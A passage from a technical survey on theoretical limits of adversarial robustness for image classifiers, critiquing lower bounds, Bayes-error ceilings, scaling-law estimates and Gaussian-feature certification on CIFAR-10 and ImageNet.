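For ℓ∞ attackers, the bound is almost always zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it becomes positive on CIFAR-10 only above a radius of 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual 8/255. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, and the bound is 50%. Pydi and Jog ran the same calculation for cats and dogs, and the bound was still zero at 40/255.

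Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between training images from every pair of classes. The closest two images from different classes are 0.21 apart (about 54/255) in CIFAR-10 and 0.09 apart (about 24/255) in SVHN. Both distances are more than twice 8/255, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no robust errors on either training set at a radius of 8/255.

With more than two classes, matching pairs can miss some of the unavoidable errors. If three images from three classes all conflict with each other, matching can use only one pair and so counts only one error, but every classifier gets at least two of the three wrong. The exact minimum number of errors is the smallest number of images whose removal leaves no conflicts, which is NP-hard to find in general. For equally common classes, the average of the two-class bounds over all pairs of classes is a valid lower bound. Pydi and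 Jog left the exact multi-class theory open and suggested a form of optimal transport that couples several distributions at once. An exact theory would not change the result for the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, because none of them conflict.

### Why a bound of zero means little

A positive bound from a sample gives some information about the underlying distribution. The best classifier for the distribution can also be used on the sample, so the lowest error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error on the distribution, though it can be far lower.

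Suppose we draw 2,000 inputs from each class of the running example and apply the matching method for an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 100. No classifier does better than chance against this attacker, but the method gives a lower bound on error of zero. Two inputs from opposite classes conflict only if they are within twice the radius, or 200, of each other. Such inputs are typically about 735 apart, and even the closest of the four million pairs are about 710 apart, so the bound stays at zero until the radius reaches about 355. Finding a single pair within 200 of each other would require examining at least 10^3000 pairs.

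The separation that Yang and colleagues measured has the same weakness, as the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates showed.

### Adding noise around each image

Pydi and Jog tried to get a more realistic bound by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. They match the images as before and then apply the formula for two Gaussians to each matched pair. If the two images are a distance D apart and the noise level is σ, the pair contributes an error of

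Q((D/2 − ε)/σ)

or 1/2 if ε exceeds D/2. The largest σ they tried is half the average distance between images of the two classes. With this much noise, the bound for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 is 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, while without noise it is zero.

Most of the 25% comes from the noise. For a pair at the average distance, D/2 equals σ, so the pair contributes Q(1), or 16%, even without an attacker. If all pairs were at the average distance, a bound of 25% would imply a σ of about 9 for pixel values that range from 0 to 1, which is too much noise for anyone to recognise a picture.

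Pydi and Jog overstate their result when they conclude that no algorithm can have an error below 25% at this radius, even if it trains on images with Gaussian noise added. The bound applies to tests on noisy images, whereas a network trained with noise normally has to classify clean images that an attacker has altered. For those images, the lower bound on error is still zero.

### Ceilings based on the Bayes error

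Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from uncertainty about labels. A photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog, and no classifier can reliably determine which it is. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verification method proves that the classifier gives the right label under every allowed perturbation. The best methods raised it from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so this ceiling would leave less than five percentage points for improvement.

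They treat robust training as fitting a blurred version of the data, in which each image spreads its label evenly over the ball of radius ε around it. Blurring can only increase the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error rises or stays the same. But spreading labels evenly models a random perturbation, which is much weaker than the worst-case one. In the running example, blurring over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 raises the Bayes error only from 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁸, whereas an attacker with the same radius forces an error of 50%.

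Zhang and Sun's main theorem errs in the opposite direction, because it counts every input whose label is at all uncertain as a robust error. In the Gaussian model, every input has some chance of belonging to either class, so the theorem would put the lowest robust error at 100% even without an attacker. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that researchers usually test only against the original label, and give a separate formula for that case.

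The separate formula isn't a strict limit either, because it measures error on the blurred data. In the one-dimensional example with μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.3, it puts the lowest robust error at 24.5%, but the classifier with its boundary at 0 achieves 24.2%.

A larger problem with the estimate for images is that Zhang and Sun need a probability density for each class in 3,072 dimensions to calculate how much the classes overlap. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds them up. As with Pydi and Jog's noise, the calculated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps, and a few thousand images per class are too few to determine the right width in so many dimensions.

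Recent networks also seem to have exceeded the ceiling, which is meant to hold for every classifier, certified or not. The certified accuracies in the comparison are for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and a ceiling at that radius must also hold at 8/255, where the attacker is stronger. The best network correctly classifies about 74% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack can miss harmful perturbations, but for the ceiling to be correct, it would have to miss them on at least 6% of all images.

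*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker goal, which allows a classifier to fail on a small share of each image's perturbations. Bayes error limits this accuracy too, but only as much as it limits accuracy against worst-case attacks with a much smaller radius.

### Perturbed images that people can't recognise

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence for a ceiling. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. The team then showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy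 would also level off near 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer show their original class.

The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the scaling law is a long extrapolation. Their best network reached 74%, so the estimated ceiling depends on the shape of the curve they chose to fit. Even if the ceiling is 90%, about 16 of the 26 percentage points this network loses would be avoidable.

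A limit of this kind is compatible with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured. A rule that looks up the nearest stored image can recover the label of a perturbed CIFAR-10 image even when no person can tell what the image shows. But this works only because the original image is among those stored, so the rule has no such advantage on a new photograph.

Researchers often cite human vision as proof that robust classification is possible, since people easily recognise most slightly altered photographs. The argument works well for individual images. If a person can still name the object in a perturbed picture, the attack hasn't erased the evidence for its class, so a network's error on that picture is avoidable. By this test, many network errors on CIFAR-10 are avoidable.

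Human accuracy on these images is less convincing as proof that a classifier with very low robust error exists, because the attacks target a network rather than the person looking at the image. Measuring a person's robust error would require finding the worst perturbation for that person, and nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Human accuracy may therefore overestimate human robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial examples that also fool people who have limited time to look.

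We also can't infer from human vision how many examples a robust learner needs, because people have years of visual experience and whatever assumptions evolution has built into the brain, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small images.

### Gaussian classes inside a network

Raw images don't follow the model in which classes are Gaussian with a common covariance, so its exact formulas for robust error don't apply to them directly. If images followed it, no classifier could beat the best linear one, but neural networks classify photographs far better than any linear rule applied to the pixels.

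The features that a network computes from an image may come closer to a Gaussian mixture than the image's pixels do. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, from May 2026, uses a pretrained image encoder with a few added layers to turn each image into 128 numbers. The researchers fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and assign a new image to the most probable class given these Gaussians and how common each class is.

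This classifier has an explicit guarantee against ℓ2 attacks. The gap between the scores of the two best classes determines how far the features can move before the answer changes. For two classes with equal spherical noise, the guaranteed distance is exactly the distance to the boundary, which is y(μ·x)/‖μ‖₂ for a correctly classified input. Dividing this distance by L, the largest factor by which the encoder stretches small changes near the image, gives the guaranteed radius for the image.

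The features don't have to be exactly Gaussian. If their distribution differs from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers it by at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the bound reaches 100 points, so no accuracy is guaranteed.

On CIFAR-10, the method has a standard accuracy of 90.1%. Its reported certified accuracy is 84.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. A ball of ℓ2 radius 0.5 contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255, so the 78.2% figure, if correct, would also exceed Zhang and Sun's ceiling. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy is 45.7% at a radius of 1. The best competing method reaches 67.0% but takes about 13 times as long per image.

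These certificates are not guaranteed to hold, because the researchers only estimate L for each image. They use a method called CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image. If the sample misses the steepest direction, the estimate of L is too low and the certified radius is too large.

All classes in both datasets pass a statistical test for normality, but this is weak evidence that photographs naturally have a Gaussian structure. The researchers train the added layers to give each class equal spread in every direction, and for ImageNet they also penalise differences from a Gaussian. The test also measures only the asymmetry and tails of each class, not the divergence κ on which the guarantee depends.

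Gaussian features also can't establish a lower limit on robust error for images. An attacker who changes the pixels by ε can move the features by at most about Lε, and perhaps not in every direction. The Gaussian formulas assume a stronger attacker, who can move the features anywhere within that distance. The formulas can therefore show that some level of robustness is achievable with this encoder, but a different encoder might achieve more.
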